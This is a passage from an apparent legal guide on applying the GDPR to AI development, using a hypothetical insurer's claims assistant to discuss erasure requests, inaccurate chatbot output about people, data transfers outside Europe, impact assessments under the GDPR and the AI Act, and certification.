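A controller can erase a person's data only if it can tell which data are theirs. Veale, Binns and Ausloos argued in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (2018) that some privacy measures prevent this. A controller may remove identifiers so thoroughly that it can no longer tell whose data it holds, while a determined attacker still can. The attacker can use other datasets and tolerate mistakes. The controller can't risk misidentifying someone, because sending one person's data to another would usually break the law.

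The paper's main example is a trial in late 2016 in which Transport for London collected more than 500 million wifi connection requests from phones at 54 stations. The agency scrambled each phone's hardware address with a secret string of characters, which it destroyed on the day collection ended. It declined to answer people's requests for their data because it considered the data anonymous. But it also refused to publish the dataset, on the grounds that someone might identify people by matching it with other data.

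In the second example, Apple stored voice recordings from its Siri assistant under a random identifier, separate from the user's account. Veale asked for his recordings. Apple refused, citing privacy by design, and said it had built no tool to retrieve them.

Article 11 of the GDPR partly supports such controllers. They need not keep or collect extra information solely to identify people for GDPR compliance. If they can show that they cannot identify someone, that person's rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

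The CNIL gives priority to minimisation. A developer that should blur the faces in a set of photographs does not have to keep the originals in case someone later asks it to find their data. But the CNIL also recommends that developers plan for such requests by telling people what information they could supply to help locate their data, such as a username, a picture or the address of a web page.

Supplying information does not always help much. In a case closed in May 2025, a Dutch complainant had asked OpenAI for their personal data in its training data. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said that it had no index of people. It searched for the complainant's verified email address and found no match, but said that such a search would not reveal every mention of the person. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of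 future training runs.

Veale and colleagues wanted controllers to keep their privacy measures, but proposed separate systems for handling people's rights and asked controllers to explain the trade-offs in their impact assessments and to the public. The wording of Article 25 supports this approach, since it requires measures that protect people's rights as well as minimise data. Article 11 should therefore excuse a controller that had a good reason to discard identifiers, but not one that never built a search tool.

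The insurer replaces real names with fake ones. If it also destroyed every link to the original files, a neighbour who knew about a fire might recognise a claim that the insurer could not. The insurer can avoid this by keeping a list that matches claim numbers to training files, without names, for as long as it keeps the training set. Only the staff who handle people's requests would need access to the list.

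### False statements about people

Erasing training data does not prevent a model from generating false information. The accuracy principle requires controllers to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for their purpose. noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI over how this duty applies to a chatbot.

The first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible. It could block answers about him, but only by blocking all information about him.

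In the second complaint, noyb (2025) represented Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third, but it correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune its model. It also suggested a fine.

Neither complaint has led to a decision. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that Ireland's regulator passed the first to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed it as pending in autumn 2026. Ireland's regulator now also leads on the Holmen complaint, which noyb lists as pending 20 months after filing. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million, but according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s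 order* (2026), the alleged breaches did not include accuracy, and the court annulled the fine over jurisdiction alone.

A preliminary question is whether every false statement an AI system makes about an identifiable person is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. For example, a murder attributed to a real man would appear fictional in a story the user asked for, but factual in an answer to "Who is this man?" This distinction fits the accuracy principle, which takes the purpose of the processing into account.

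OpenAI has warned users that its answers may be wrong, but a warning does not correct them. Fine-tuning the model for each complainant is not a promising remedy either, because it would come after the harm and might fail when someone rephrased the question. A developer can do more by designing the system to answer questions about private individuals from sources it shows to the user, rather than from memory, and to decline when it finds none. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT might be less likely to repeat the story about Holmen now that it searches the web.

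The insurer's assistant already works from the claim file. The insurer could also require each statement in a summary to link to the passage that supports it, and have the handler check the summary before saving it. If the file contained an error, correcting the file and the search index would be enough for later summaries, but the insurer would still have to correct any summaries it had already saved or sent.

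### 600 erasure requests a year

Suppose the 1.2 million claims came from 300,000 customers, 600 of whom ask for erasure each year. The training set contains one file from each of 20,000 claimants. If these claimants are all customers and the requests are spread evenly, about 40 of the 600 requests will come from people whose files are in the training set (600 × 20,000 ÷ 300,000). The insurer can deal with the other 560 without retraining.

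Suppose also that each retraining costs €6,000, mostly for staff to repeat the release tests. This figure is invented too.

| Policy | Retrainings a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain after every request | 600 | €3.6 million |
| Retrain after every request that affects the training set | 40 | €240,000 |
| Retrain every quarter | 4 | €24,000 |
| Retrain every ten weeks | About 5 | About €31,000 |

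The CNIL allows controllers to group requests and retrain periodically, using the two-month extension if necessary and filters if retraining will take longer. If training and testing took two weeks, quarterly retraining would exceed the extended limit of three months, because someone who asked just after the cut-off date would wait three and a half months. Retraining every ten weeks would reduce the longest wait to 12 weeks, for about €7,000 more a year.

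To use the extension, the insurer would have to tell each of the 40 people about the delay and the reason for it within the first month. Eight requests in ten weeks are not many, so it would have to argue that retraining and testing a model are complex. Meanwhile, it should immediately delete the person's file from the training set, along with any other copies it has no reason to keep. The check that blocks names and addresses not found in the open file would serve as the filter, so the insurer would not need a blacklist.

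On those terms the delay is defensible, because the training files contain fake names and no injury claims, and only claims handlers can use the model. If the model had revealed details of the person's claim, the delay would not be defensible, and the insurer should withdraw the model, let handlers use the unmodified one with search, and retrain at once. Retraining costs €6,000, which the insurer could not credibly call disproportionate.

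## When does building an AI system send data outside Europe?

An AI project that lets a contractor outside Europe view personal data on a screen is sending that data outside Europe, even if no files are moved. "Europe" here means the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The GDPR calls any other country a third country. Chapter V of the GDPR (Articles 44 to 50) permits transfers to third countries only on certain conditions, which are meant to protect people when their data reach a place where the GDPR is hard to enforce or where the authorities have wider powers to demand data.

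### What counts as a transfer

The GDPR does not define a transfer. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), a transfer takes place if all of the following are true:

- The GDPR applies to the exporter, a controller or processor, for the processing in question.
- The exporter sends the data to another controller or processor, the importer, or makes the data available to it.
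- The importer is in a third country, even if the GDPR applies to the importer too.

Applied to an AI project, these criteria give the following results:

| Activity | Transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a US company's servers in the US | Yes | A separate organisation in a third country receives the data |
| Sending a claimant's details to a model that another company hosts abroad | Yes | The prompt contains personal data |
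| Letting an annotation firm abroad view files stored in Europe | Yes | Remote access makes the data available |
| Giving a supplier's support staff abroad access to logs | Yes | The EDPB counts granting access rights as making data available |
| An employed engineer logs in on a business trip | No | The engineer is part of the controller |
| An engineer at a foreign subsidiary logs in | Often | Companies in one group can be separate controllers or processors |
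| Downloading a model from abroad | No | The user's own data stay where they are |

The transfer rules still apply when data leaves Europe through a European intermediary. If a French software company forwards its customers' prompts to a model in a third country, the French company is the exporter, but its customers are still responsible as controllers. Even without a transfer, a controller must consider the risks of processing data abroad. The EDPB suggests that a controller may have to stop employees from taking their laptops to certain countries.

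### The legal routes

The simplest way to send personal data outside Europe lawfully is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Japan and the UK have such decisions, so an exporter can send data there without adding safeguards specific to the transfer.

For most other countries, exporters use standard contractual clauses (SCCs), which are contract terms written by the Commission in which the importer promises to protect the data. These terms can't bind a foreign government, so in *Schrems II* (2020) the Court of Justice required exporters to check whether the destination country's law and practice allow the importer to keep its promises. If they don't, the exporter must compensate with extra safeguards or stop the transfer.

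Binding corporate rules cover transfers within a corporate group and need a supervisory authority's approval. They would not cover the hypothetical insurer's transfers to an outside annotation firm. Approved codes of conduct and certifications can also provide a basis for transfers.

Article 49 contains narrow exceptions, such as those for explicit consent or legal claims. They might cover sending one file to a foreign court, but they are a poor basis for sending thousands of files to annotators.

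### TikTok and remote access from China

The largest recent transfer case depended on how well TikTok had assessed foreign law. TikTok stored European users' data in the US and Singapore, and staff in China accessed it remotely, according to Echo Live's *TikTok given permission to challenge €530m fine over transfer of personal data*. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that it had fined TikTok €530 million, with €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to inform users properly. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless it complied within six months.

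TikTok breached the GDPR by failing to demonstrate that the data had protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. The regulator did not need to prove that the Chinese authorities had obtained any data.

In June 2026, Ireland's High Court upheld the findings of infringement against TikTok. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), TikTok had argued that a controller need only satisfy itself that the data are protected, but the court held that the controller's assessment must be adequate and that a regulator may examine it. A regulator that finds a gap can establish a breach without doing its own study of the foreign law. The court also held that a privacy notice must name the countries to which the data go.

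The court did, however, set aside the corrective orders against TikTok and tell the regulator to reconsider them. It found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law. The regulator had also failed to explain why the pseudonymisation and other privacy measures in Project Clover, TikTok's European data security programme, did not justify a different order. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* that the transfers could continue while the regulator reconsidered.

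The June ruling upheld the regulator's power to fine TikTok but left the amount for a later judgment, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). In July, Newman's *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (2026) reported that the EU Court of Justice was due to give guidance relevant to TikTok's appeal against the fine.

TikTok also gave the regulator incorrect evidence about where it stored data. In April 2025 it told the regulator that some European data had been stored on servers in China, contradicting its earlier evidence, and the regulator opened a second inquiry that July. An assessment of foreign law is reliable only if the data flow map it is based on is accurate, and an AI team that overlooks a log or a backup could make the same mistake.

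### DeepSeek: an app and a model

In January 2025, Italy's supervisory authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that offers a chatbot app, what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Berlin's authority later asked DeepSeek to remove the app from German app stores, stop transferring data to China or meet the legal requirements for the transfers. DeepSeek did not comply. In June 2025, the Berlin authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, because it considered the transfers unlawful.

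Under the EDPB's criteria, people who type their own details into a foreign app are not exporters, so they are not making a transfer. But a foreign controller subject to the GDPR makes a transfer when it passes the data to a processor outside Europe, and the Berlin authority said that DeepSeek used processors in China. If an employee pastes a client's file into such an app at work, the employer becomes the exporter.

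None of this applies to a company that runs DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own European servers, as long as the surrounding software sends no data out. The company still has to check the model's training and security.

### How secure is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework?

The US has an adequacy decision that covers only organisations certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which began in 2023. These organisations publicly commit to the framework's rules, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that break their commitments. More than 3,700 were taking part in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020.

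Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new decision. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about US intelligence agencies, was not independent. He also objected that the agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. On 3 September 2025, the General Court dismissed his case. It accepted that judicial review after collection was sufficient.

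The General Court assessed US law as it stood when the Commission adopted the adequacy decision in 2023. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that the Court of Justice had previously considered the situation at the time of the appeal. The General Court's ruling therefore barely covers later events. In January 2025, the Trump administration removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one of the oversight bodies on which the General Court relied, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*.

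Latombe appealed that October. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists four grounds. Two concern the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges and whether that court is a tribunal established by law. The other two concern bulk collection without prior authorisation and the US president's power to secretly update the permitted objectives of such collection. The appeal was still pending in mid-November 2026.

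A newer threat came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners without a specific cause. Talus (2026), the chair of the EDPB, reminded the Commission in her letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* that its adequacy decision expressly relies on the protection against removal that the court had just abolished, and asked it to assess the consequences.

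According to Duball, Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said in November that the assessment was continuing and that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Her US counterpart, Alex Greenstein, said the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments. Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the president's power to remove commissioners rules out oversight comparable to the European standard, even if the president cannot give them direct orders. Greenstein's point does not answer this, because a regulator can have full legal powers and still be reluctant to use them against the president's wishes.

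Max Schrems, whose cases overturned both earlier arrangements, was preparing a new challenge but had not filed it by November. Exporters can rely on the framework until the Commission or the Court of Justice ends it, but a project that will run for several years needs a fallback.

Standard contractual clauses (SCCs) are the usual fallback, and Klingvall stressed that *Slaughter* does not affect them. They would help less if Latombe won on surveillance. An exporter that uses SCCs for the US must also assess US surveillance law, and it would normally rely on the same safeguards and review court that Latombe is challenging.

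### Data that stay in Europe under a foreign owner

Many US cloud companies offer to store and process data only in Europe, through a European subsidiary. Under the EDPB's guidelines, using the subsidiary is not a transfer if nobody outside Europe has access to the data, even though the parent company is foreign.

The data may still be exposed to foreign law, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, wherever it is stored. If the subsidiary obeyed such a demand, the disclosure would be a transfer. Obeying against its customer's instructions would also make the subsidiary a controller for that disclosure. Before hiring the subsidiary, the customer must therefore assess whether it offers the "sufficient guarantees" required by Article 28.

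A company's promise to keep data in Europe does not rule out disclosure to US authorities. In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the company would never hand French data to US authorities without French approval, though he said it had not happened. How much this matters depends on the data, since US investigators are less likely to want a Belgian household's storm damage claim than an asylum lawyer's case files.

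### Is publishing a model's weights a transfer?

Suppose a European developer publishes weights from which people can extract personal data, and users in 100 countries download them.

The best argument that a public download is not a transfer comes from *Lindqvist* (2003). A Swedish church volunteer had put information about her colleagues on a website. The Court of Justice held that loading data onto a page hosted in the EU was not a transfer to a third country, even though people there could read it. The Court reasoned that the special rules on transfers would otherwise become general rules for the internet. A public download also has no chosen importer with whom the developer could sign standard contractual clauses (SCCs).

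The opposing argument is that publishing model weights can be a transfer under the EDPB's wording, because it makes the data available to companies abroad, and those that use the weights may be controllers. *Lindqvist* concerned a web page under an older law, whereas a developer publishes weights so that others will take complete copies. If publication never counted as a transfer, a developer could avoid Chapter V by giving data to everyone instead of to one company.

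*Lindqvist* is still the closest ruling, and the EDPB cites it in its guidelines without suggesting that it is out of date. Openly publishing a model from a European host is therefore probably not a transfer, though no court has decided this for model weights. It would be a transfer if the developer approved each foreign company before the company could download the model, because the developer would then be giving the data to a known importer. Uploading the weights to a repository run by a company in the US would also be a transfer to that company.

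The duty of data protection by default limits public access to personal data. If a model's weights contain personal data, this limit is a bigger obstacle for the developer than the transfer rules in Chapter V, and the developer has to deal with it first.

### Designing the transfers out

A controller largely determines its transfers when it chooses its host, its model and its contractors, which is the stage at which Article 25 first applies. Several designs reduce transfers, but each leaves a problem:

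- **European hosting** avoids routine transfers if the support staff are in Europe too. It does not stop a foreign parent from receiving an order for the data.
- **Running an open-weight model locally** keeps prompts away from the model's developer. It does nothing about annotators abroad or unlawful data in the original training set, and the controller needs the skill to secure its own servers.
- **Pseudonymising data before sending them** can be an effective addition to SCCs, according to the EDPB's Recommendations 01/2020. The extra information must stay in Europe, and foreign authorities must be unable to identify people from what they already know. Free text often fails the second condition. Pseudonymised data sent to a processor still fall under the transfer rules.
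- **Holding the encryption keys in Europe** protects stored files and backups. Training normally requires the software to decrypt the data, however. The same recommendations found no effective technical measure for a cloud provider that needs readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive access. Chips that keep data encrypted in memory may reduce this problem, but the controller then has to trust the chip's design.
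- **Federated training** keeps the original records at home, but sending model updates to a server abroad can still be a transfer if they reveal personal data. Putting the server in Europe avoids that transfer but not the risk of leaks.

### The insurer's cloud and its annotators

The hypothetical insurer should sign its cloud contract with the provider's European subsidiary and limit storage, training and support to Europe. Fine-tuning on 20,000 redacted files would then involve no transfer. The provider's support staff might need help from colleagues in the US, so error reports should leave out extracts from claim files. For any personal data still in the reports, the insurer could rely on the Data Privacy Framework if the US company was certified. The contract should already include SCCs as a fallback.

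The search index poses a more serious risk than the training set because it covers all 1.2 million files, including medical reports. The insurer cannot remove this risk by holding the encryption keys, since the system must decrypt passages to search them. It should run the index of complete files on its own servers or with a host that has no parent company outside Europe, if this is at least as secure. The finished model would have to run there too, because it receives passages from the index. The insurer could still use the US-owned cloud for fine-tuning, which needs the most computing power but only for a short time.

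Letting the annotators in India view the redacted files is a transfer, even though the files stay on a European platform. India has no adequacy decision, so the insurer needs SCCs and an assessment of Indian law, particularly two statutes. The Information Technology Act 2000 lets the government order the interception and decryption of data. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 exempts Indian contractors from most of its duties when they process foreigners' data for a foreign client, though they must still keep the data secure. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the contract and the design.

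The insurer could avoid the transfer by hiring annotators in Europe. At 15 minutes each, 20,000 summaries would take 5,000 hours, so if European annotators charged €20 an hour more (an invented figure), they would cost an extra €100,000. The insurer can choose the cheaper Indian firm only if the data would be effectively protected in India.

On the facts so far, it probably is. The files contain no injury claims, fake details replace the real ones, and the table linking the two stays in Europe. The annotators could view the files but not download them, and the firm would have to report any government request that it could lawfully disclose. The insurer should start only after the redaction has passed its test, and should give any file about a widely reported event to its own staff. If its assessment found that the Indian authorities could realistically obtain the files and identify claimants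 from them, it should pay for annotators in Europe.

The insurer had planned to write to customers six weeks before training. Labelling comes earlier, so the insurer should send the letters six weeks before the annotators see any files, and should name India in them.

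## How does the impact assessment fit with Article 25?

So far, the invented insurer has judged its risks one decision at a time, including those from the medical reports in its search index and the annotators in India. Article 35 requires a controller to bring such judgements together in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. A DPIA is a written analysis of what the controller plans to do, why it needs to, what could go wrong for people and how it will reduce those risks.

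### When does a project need a DPIA?

Article 35(3) lists three kinds of processing that always need a DPIA:

- extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale processing of special category data or data on criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public.

In other cases the controller has to judge the risk. The main guidance is *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of regulators that preceded the EDPB. It sets out nine criteria, which the table applies to the insurer's assistant.

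| Criterion | Does the assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | No, as long as it does not score claimants |
| Automated decisions with legal or similar effects | No, a handler decides every claim |
| Systematic monitoring | Possibly, because logs record what each handler asks |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes, the search index contains medical reports |
| Large scale | Yes, the index covers 1.2 million files |
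| Combining datasets in ways people would not expect | Possibly, because handlers can search across claims |
| Vulnerable people | Yes, they include injured claimants |
| Innovative use of technology | Probably, though less clearly as language models become routine |
| Preventing people from using a right, service or contract | No, it does not decide who gets paid |

The Working Party expects processing that meets two of its criteria to need a DPIA in most cases, and says that one can be enough. The insurer's assistant clearly meets three. It would need a DPIA even without this guidance, because indexing so many medical reports is large-scale processing of special category data. Leaving injury claims out of the training set does not change this.

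Planned safeguards do not remove the need for a DPIA either. The Article 29 Working Party applies its criteria regardless of the measures the controller plans, so the insurer could not skip the assessment by pointing to its redaction tool. A controller whose processing meets the criteria but who considers the risk low must record its reasons and the views of its data protection officer (DPO), who monitors its compliance.

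### What it must contain, and when to consult the regulator

A DPIA must contain at least four things:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people
- the measures the controller plans to take against those risks.

The controller must ask its DPO for advice and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned. The insurer could survey its customers or ask a consumer group. If it decided not to, the Working Party would expect it to record why.

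If the risk is still high after the planned measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before processing starts. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*). It can also suspend these periods while it waits for information. The authority's silence does not count as approval, because the authority can still intervene later.

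The Working Party reads Article 36, together with the recitals, as requiring consultation when the risk remains high after safeguards. Read literally, the article could require consultation whenever a project would be high-risk *without* safeguards, which would cover nearly every project that needs a DPIA. The Working Party's examples of unacceptable remaining risk include consequences that people may not be able to overcome, such as losing a job, and harm that is obviously going to happen, such as when the controller has left a well-known security flaw unpatched.

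The maximum fine for breaching Article 35 or 36 is the same as for Article 25, and it applies to a badly conducted DPIA as well as a missing one.

### Two duties that depend on each other

Article 25 requires technical and organisational measures for all processing of personal data, while Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) only where the processing is likely to result in a high risk. A sports club with an ordinary membership database must comply with Article 25 but probably doesn't need a DPIA. A hospital that wrote an excellent DPIA but never built the safeguards it described would breach Article 25.

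In a high-risk project, each duty supplies something the other needs. Risk is one of the four factors that determine which measures are appropriate under Article 25, and the DPIA is where the controller works it out. The measures in turn determine how much risk remains. The two therefore have to develop together:

| Point in the project | What the insurer learns from the DPIA | What it does under Article 25 |
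|---|---|---|
| Concept | Training on claim files could expose claimants | Tries search and RAG first |
| Design | Handlers could see medical reports from other people's claims | Builds two separate search indexes |
| Testing | Which risks most need evidence | Measures missed names and tries to extract training data |
| Release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Fixes the default settings |
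| Use | A new attack or purpose has changed the risk | Adds or replaces measures |

The Article 29 Working Party says a controller should start the DPIA as early as practicable in the design, even if it does not yet know all the details, and repeat individual steps as the project develops. Expecting to update the DPIA later is not a valid reason to postpone it. After release, Article 35(11) requires a review at least when the risk changes.

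The insurer should have a first version of the impact assessment ready before it selects files for its 5,000-file pilot, because the pilot already processes personal data. It can then extend the assessment to cover the 20,000 files, the annotators in India and the live assistant, making a new decision before each step.

A DPIA written after training comes too late to satisfy Article 35 or to show compliance with Article 25. Article 35 requires the assessment before the processing, and training is processing. Article 25 requires the controller to choose suitable measures while it is still deciding on its data and architecture. A controller that did this without writing a DPIA would have breached Article 35 but perhaps not Article 25, though it would need other records from the time to prove that it chose the measures then.

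Late assessments also leave fewer remedies. If a DPIA shows before training that the redaction tool misses too many names, the insurer can improve the tool, but once the model is trained, the insurer has to retrain it or rely on filters.

### When one company trains the model and another uses it

Each company assesses the processing it controls. The developer's DPIA covers collecting the training data and training the model. The customer's DPIA covers the data its staff enter, the records it connects to the system and what it does with the answers. In the Working Party's smart meter example, the manufacturer can assess its product and share the results, but a utility company that installs the meters must still carry out its own DPIA.

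For a useful assessment, the customer needs information that usually only the developer has:

- what personal data the training set contained and where they came from, so that the customer can check whether the training was lawful
- which extraction attacks the developer tried, and on which version of the model
- known errors, including any groups of people for whom the model works less well
- for a hosted model, what the service stores by default, for how long and in which country
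- notice of changes to the model, so that the customer knows when to revise its DPIA.

Unlike a processor, the developer of a downloaded model does not have to help with the DPIA, so the hypothetical insurer can only read what the developer has published and run its own tests. If the insurer can't find out what the training set contained, it should record that as an unknown rather than rate the risk as low because nobody has reported a problem.

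The AI Act partly fills this gap for high-risk AI systems. Its Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions covering the system's use, including its intended purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Article 26(9) requires deployers to use that information when they carry out a DPIA. This helps deployers, but the instructions are about using the system safely and need not explain the legal basis for training or how much the model memorised.

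The rule would probably not help the insurer. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not summarising claims for a human handler.

### The AI Act's own impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act introduces a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the Act as a product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly protects fundamental rights. This difference helps explain why the FRIA and the GDPR's impact assessment apply to different organisations at different times.

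| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any controller | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance |
| What triggers it | Processing of personal data that is likely to be high-risk | First use of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure |
| Does it cover training? | Yes | No |
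| Does it need personal data? | Yes | No |
| Role of the authority | Controller consults it if high risk remains | Deployer notifies it of the results |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |

The DPIA and the FRIA overlap because a DPIA must also consider rights other than privacy, such as freedom from discrimination. Under the law reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already meets one of the FRIA requirements. A bank that scores loan applicants could therefore prepare one file for both. dpdenxarxa.cat's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the two assessments and includes an entry on whether training the AI is lawful. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) sets out the elements of a model template for the FRIA alone.

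The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) matters more than the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for the design of a model. A deployer carries out a FRIA before using a system, but another company may have finished training it by then. The deployer could respond to the FRIA by rejecting the system or supervising it more closely, but can't change which records went into the training set.

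#### Dates and guidance

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 13, 26 and 27, but did not delay the DPIA. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation also clarifies a grace period for existing systems.

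On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft FRIA template with an explanatory notice. It is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it.

Broader guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together is taking longer. In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS said that the EDPB and the Commission would issue joint guidelines later in the year. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* list risk assessment among the guidelines' topics. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year, but neither seems to have appeared by early December.

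### A common template and EU-wide lists

The EDPB adopted version 1.0 of a DPIA template on 10 March 2026 and invited comments until 9 June. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) says that using the template is voluntary, and that national authorities will afterwards either adopt it as their only template or align their own with it. The EDPB does not seem to have published a final version yet.

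The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has a separate table for Article 25, in which the controller lists its measures, discusses how appropriate and effective they are, and marks each one as planned, partially implemented or implemented. Under the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), a measure counts as implemented only if it is operating in the live environment and there is evidence that it works, so a redaction tool that the insurer has bought but not tested would not qualify.

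The template also separates risks caused by failures and attacks from those that exist even when the system works as designed. This is valuable for AI because a DPIA that considered only security would miss many of the ways a model can harm people. For example, the insurer's target allows its assistant to omit 4% of important details. Even if the assistant meets that target, some handlers will read incomplete summaries, and the DPIA should examine whether claimants could lose money as a result.

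The template's main weakness for AI projects is that it has no fields for a model's training or memorisation, so the insurer would have to add its extraction tests and the history of its training data.

At present, each national authority publishes a list of processing that requires a DPIA and may publish a list of exempt processing. To make the first lists more consistent, the EDPB issued 22 opinions in September 2018 asking some authorities to add entries and others to remove them, as Rijo recounts. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would replace the national lists with EU-wide ones. It would also have the EDPB draft a common template and methodology, which the Commission would then adopt in an implementing act, according to Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*.

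A company working in several countries would find one list easier to use. Tying Article 25 to the lists could also show controllers where regulators expect the strongest measures. But negotiators would have to make clear that processing exempt from an impact assessment still needs data protection by design, because that duty applies whether or not the risk is high. For now the lists are only a proposal, and the national ones still apply.

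### How reliable are DPIAs in practice?

Controllers do not have to publish their DPIAs, so outsiders mostly see the ones that regulators have investigated or that public bodies have chosen to release. These are not a representative sample, but they show how much their quality can vary.

British law has a DPIA duty very similar to the EU's. In October 2023, the British regulator provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of its My AI chatbot, particularly to children, before launching it. Snap then carried out a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. SURF's assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot worked much better because it gave SURF a basis for negotiating changes.

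The controller rates the risks of its own project, and it has an incentive to rate them lower because a "high" rating can delay the project by 14 weeks or more. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low in one DPIA and still received a fine under Article 35. A reader should look first at what the controller tested, because a rating is only as reliable as the evidence for it.

### An extract from the insurer's DPIA

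This extract follows the order of the EDPB's template and uses four levels for both likelihood and severity. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A handler reads a medical report from a claim they are not handling |
| Cause | One index lets every handler search all 1.2 million files |
| Effect on people | A colleague or neighbour learns about an illness |
| Rating before measures | Likelihood 4, severity 3: high |
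| Measures | Complete files open only to their own handlers; injury claims left out of the index for searches across claims |
| Evidence | Before: 210 of 1,500 test searches returned medical details from another claim. After: none did |
| Rating after measures | Likelihood 2, severity 3: medium |
| Decision | Conditionally approved: repeat the test on the release version and check the index for misfiled injury claims |

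The severity stays the same because the measures make disclosure less likely but do not make a medical report less sensitive. The EDPB's template warns that a risk may be unacceptable even at a low likelihood if the harm would be very severe, so the insurer should not simply multiply likelihood by severity and approve anything below a set score.

The second test found no disclosures in 1,500 searches, which shows with about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.2%. If handlers made 2,000 such searches a day, that could still mean up to four disclosures daily, so the insurer may not yet have grounds to reduce the likelihood to 1. An automated test of 30,000 typical searches without a disclosure would lower the limit to about one every five days. Checking the index directly would also help, because the most likely remaining cause is an injury claim filed under the wrong type.

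If the second test had still found many medical reports and the insurer had been unable to fix the problem, the risk would have stayed high. The insurer would then have had to consult the regulator or remove the search across claims. Removing the search would have been quicker, and handlers could still have used the assistant to summarise their own files.

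## What can certification and standards prove?

A controller judges its own project in an impact assessment, but in certification an independent body checks the processing against criteria that a regulator has approved. Under Article 25(3), a certification is only "an element" of proof, so the controller still needs other evidence, such as its own test results.

### Who writes, approves and checks the criteria

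The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2018 on certification and identifying certification criteria* (2019) explain the procedure in Articles 42 and 43:

1. A scheme owner, which can be a regulator or a private company, writes the criteria.
2. The national supervisory authority approves them after an opinion from the EDPB. If the scheme is meant for all member states, the EDPB itself can approve the criteria as a European Data Protection Seal.
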